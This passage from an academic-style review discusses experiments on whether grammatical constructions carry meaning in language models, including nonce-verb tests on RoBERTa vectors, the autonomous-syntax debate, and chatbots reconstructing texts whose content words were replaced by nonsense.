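Li and colleagues adapted two of these experiments to language models. For the first, they generated sets of 16 sentences that combined four verbs with four patterns. Two of the verbs would give sentences like these:

| Pattern | With "throw" | With "slice" |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive | Nina threw the ball | Omar sliced the cake |
| Two objects | Ruth threw Ben a towel | Carl sliced Eva some cheese |
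| Caused motion | Ivan threw the coat over the chair | Mia sliced the carrots into the soup |
| Resultative | Leo threw the door open | Zoe sliced the rope apart |

In the original experiment, 17 people sorted such sentences into four piles by overall meaning, and their piles were closer to a sort by pattern than to a sort by verb. Li and colleagues used a clustering program to divide the models' sentence vectors into four groups. With vectors from RoBERTa, a masked model trained on 30 billion tokens, the program also grouped sentences more by pattern. Among the smaller versions of RoBERTa, only the one trained on a million tokens grouped sentences more by verb, while the one trained on ten million grouped them more by pattern. But the patterns also differ in length and function words. The people were asked to sort by meaning, whereas the vectors can also reflect these other differences,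 which the clustering program could have used.

The second experiment is closer to the question. Li and colleagues filled four templates with random real words, 5,000 times each:

| Pattern | Nonce example | Common verb with the matching meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects | She traded her the epicenter | gave |
| Resultative | He cut it seasonal | made |
| Caused motion | He registered it on the diamond | put |
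| Removal | He declined it from her | took |

They then measured the distance from the random verb's vector to the average vector of each common verb in ordinary text. The verb with the matching meaning was nearest in all four patterns. With the rarer verbs "handed", "turned", "placed" and "removed", the matching verb was always nearest or second nearest. Every random verb was equally likely to appear in every pattern, so the random verbs themselves can't explain this.

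Li and colleagues discuss whether function words might explain the result. "From" occurs only in the removal template and "on" only in the caused-motion one, but the result also held for the other two templates, which contain no such informative words. They find another objection harder to answer. A verb's vector contains information about its neighbours, and by one estimate 87% of the uses of "give" have two objects. "Traded" may therefore have been close to "gave" because both vectors encoded the presence of two objects, without either encoding a transfer. A condition with verbs like "transferred" could have helped to separate the two explanations, but Li and colleagues left it out because one of its verbs was too rare. They suggest testing whether a model infers from the sentence with "traded" that someone received the epicenter.

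Replacing real words with invented ones is meant to remove meaning and leave grammar, but in at least one case it did the opposite. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), a newer study, finds that models can interpret invented words from the context and the construction much as people do, including shifts like the one in "She drank the whole bottle", where a container stands for its contents. But the models did not extend a familiar grammatical restriction to invented words. English speakers say "the child is asleep" but not "the asleep child", and they also avoid placing invented adjectives of this type before a noun. The models followed the restriction only for real words, although they may not have identified the invented words as adjectives of this type.

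### The case for autonomous syntax

Chomsky wrote in 1957 that grammar is "autonomous and independent of meaning", a line that *Using NLU in Context for Question Answering* (2017) quotes and rejects. Someone who agrees with Chomsky can still accept the results of every experiment above. Autonomy means that the rules for building sentences don't refer to meaning. People can still use structure to interpret a sentence, which is how they know that "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" mean different things. On this view, the structure of "He daxed her the norp" leads a reader to interpret it as a transfer, but the transfer isn't part of the structure.

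Priming gives this reply some support, because people who have read a sentence are more likely to reuse its structure even if the sentence was absurd. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) notes this in explaining why it tests models on sentences like "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate". But that sentence, though absurd, still describes a transfer. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment that favours Goldberg, because sentences with the same abstract syntax primed each other only if they also shared a construction.

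Acevedo and colleagues consider their results compatible with autonomous syntax, because the semantic ablation hardly affected syntax, while the syntactic one did affect meaning. But construction grammar could explain the effect on meaning equally well, since removing a pattern should also remove its meaning. The two views differ on whether the idea of transfer in a template's centroid counts as syntax or as a consequence of syntax. The centroid can't show which view is right, because it is an average that contains both.

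For most purposes, researchers can leave this dispute unsettled, as long as they don't treat "shared by the group" and "free of meaning" as the same thing.

### Recovering meaning from nonsense

A model might work out roughly what the missing words were, even if the pattern had no meaning of its own. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all content words in various texts with random strings and asked chatbots to translate the result into ordinary English. They kept the function words, word order and endings such as "-ed", and in some texts the numbers.

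One passage explained that US federal law takes priority over state law. The altered version began "In the Staught Splunk, sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint". Gemini 2.5 Pro reconstructed the legal principle almost completely, but it got the example wrong, giving cigarette warnings instead of hearing aid labels, which suggests it hadn't simply remembered the source.

Other texts were too new to have been in the training data. In a sports article from the day of the test, Gemini correctly translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "88 receptions for 884 yards". It probably recognized American football from the numbers, and it then supplied real team names, though the wrong ones. In a post about whether a kind of Dutch bacon is safe to eat raw, OpenAI's o3 took the food to be the seasoning MSG. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas restored one word, "Netherlands", o3 changed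 its answer to smoked beef.

These are selected examples. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also measured the similarity between the originals and translations of 150 passages of about 250 words each, using vectors from an OpenAI model. This measure has the same weakness as a matched group, because the original and the translation share many function words and much of their structure. A fairer baseline would be the similarity between the original and an unrelated text with the same function words.

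The results are a greater problem for long texts than for single sentences. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas acknowledge that "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" is hopelessly ambiguous alone, since it could be about eating a toasted bagel or buying a used book. A model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair", only when it appeared within a longer passage that was also mostly nonsense. *Effects of Structure and Meaning on Cortical Tracking of Linguistic Units* similarly notes that readers can combine the words of the Jabberwocky sentences used in brain research into an interpretation, but that it remains underspecified. Acevedo and colleagues' sentences have at most ten words, so they give a model little chance to recover specific content.

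How researchers group sentences also matters. If a group consists of many nonce versions of one passage with the function words and numbers left in place, every version contains the same clues to the original, so averaging preserves the clues instead of cancelling them. A group of unrelated sentences that share a template is safer. To check for remaining clues, researchers could ask a model to reconstruct the originals from the nonce versions, or train a classifier to identify the originals' topics. If either does better than chance, the nonce versions still contain information about the original content.

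*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tested a different ability, following the rules of an invented language that a prompt describes without examples. In one task, the prompt listed rare pairs of letters. When the prompt only mentioned them and asked for an ordinary English story, these pairs made up a median of 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's stories. When it presented them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the median was 57%. Qwen (with its reasoning mode on) and OLMo showed a similar contrast. For Llama, the only model tested without instruction training, the difference was not reliable.

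In another task, the correct translations shared no characters with the prompt. This was the hardest task, but some models still produced exact matches. The models couldn't rely on familiar English function words and endings, which Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas's texts kept. The experiment doesn't show that models recover meaning from nonsense, because the prompt stated the rules.

To build matched sentences whose template has no associations from the training data, researchers could describe an invented word order and invented function words in a prompt, then generate a group of sentences in that language. The template would never have occurred in recipes or children's stories, so it couldn't have acquired their register. A model might still translate each sentence into English internally and bring back the associations of the English pattern. Researchers could check for this by comparing the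 sentences' vectors with those of their English translations.
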